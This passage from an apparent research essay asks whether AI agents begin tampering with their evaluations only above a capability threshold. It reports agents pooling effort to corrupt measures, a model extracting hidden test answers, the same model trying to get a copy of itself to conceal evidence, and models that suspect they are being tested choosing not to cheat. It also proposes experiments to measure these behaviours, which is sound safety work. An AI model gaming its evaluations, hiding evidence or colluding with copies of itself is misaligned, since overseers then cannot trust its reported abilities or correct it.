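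Cooperation changed the returns too. Wang and Huang's model has a single agent that pays the whole cost of degrading its evaluation. Suppose five agents in the lump-sum model share the cost of 5 equally, and each gains the extra point. Each then starts corrupting the measure at the budget where

2√B = 2√(B − 1) + 1

which is about 1.6, compared with 27.6 for an agent acting alone. The message board allowed this kind of sharing, since one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Some agents went further than the model predicts and gave up their own chance of success for the group. METR reports one researcher's comment that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain part of this.

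This evidence doesn't rule out a capability threshold. Nearly all the agents came from two models, and METR did not compare how often agents with different budgets tampered on the same task. Weaker models with the same impossible tasks might have given up. But anyone who attributes the cheating to capability alone would have to explain why it usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible.

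### A capability estimate that cheating distorts

Any test of the threshold needs a measure of capability, and cheating can corrupt that measure too. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs, for example, the model extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

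| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |
| Not at all, by discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which underestimates a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it may not be able to do. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond other models of its time.

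The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If researchers plotted tampering against time horizon to look for a threshold, this model's position on the horizontal axis would depend on how they counted its cheating.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because it might have learned to avoid detection. In one of the incidents OpenAI had shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

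### How to test for a threshold

A better experiment would use one model and vary only its effort budget, for example by allowing it 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 steps. The experimenter would then know the budget exactly, even if the agent corrupted its score. Different models would also differ in their training, which the AI Security Institute's results suggest has a large effect on cheating.

Every task would need an honest solution that the model could sometimes reach at each budget. Researchers could confirm this by first running the tasks with no opportunity to cheat. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic added a hacking task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. Developers need to know what a model does when honest work fails, and such a task can show them. But they can't use it to locate the threshold Wang and Huang describe, because honest work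 earns nothing at any budget.

Degrading the evaluation would have to take the same number of steps and bring the same benefit every time. For the billing agent, a reviewer might have one hour to look for security faults and give full marks if they found none. The agent could then earn full marks either by writing secure code or by spending 20 steps making the code too tangled to check. This would test Wang and Huang's conjecture about work that is hard to judge. A separate version, in which the agent could alter a decoy scoring file, would test for tampering.

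Researchers would measure true quality with hidden tests and reviewers who had as much time as they needed. To measure how much effort the agent put into obscuring the code, they would keep a complete record of its steps out of its reach. They would have to train a separate copy of the model for each condition, as in a test of the claim about tools, because changing the budget of a finished model would test only whether the model could work out the advantage for itself.

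If Wang and Huang are right, the agent will put no effort into obscuring its work at small budgets and some at large ones. If the first step costs almost nothing, as Crocker and Slemrod assume for managers, the agent will put in some effort at every budget. Changing the cost of the opportunity would give a sharper test, because doubling it raises the threshold almost fourfold in the lump-sum model. If the observed threshold didn't move, a comparison of returns would be a poor explanation for it.

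Researchers could then hold the budget fixed and make the honest work harder. Thaman found more exploits on harder tasks in all 13 models, which suggests obscuring would increase here too. If it did, the threshold would depend on the task as well as the agent, so a developer couldn't state it as a single level of capability.

Finding no cases in a small number of runs doesn't show that a behavior is absent. If none of 100 agents obscures its work, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At the rate of tampering that Denison and colleagues observed, researchers would need about 2,200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With too few runs at small budgets, they could miss rare cases there and mistake a gradual increase for a sudden start.

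The agent may also realise that it is in an experiment. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and a model that suspects a trap may choose not to corrupt the measure. An agent with 1,000 steps has more time to become suspicious than one with 10, so suspicion could grow with the step budget and hide a real threshold.
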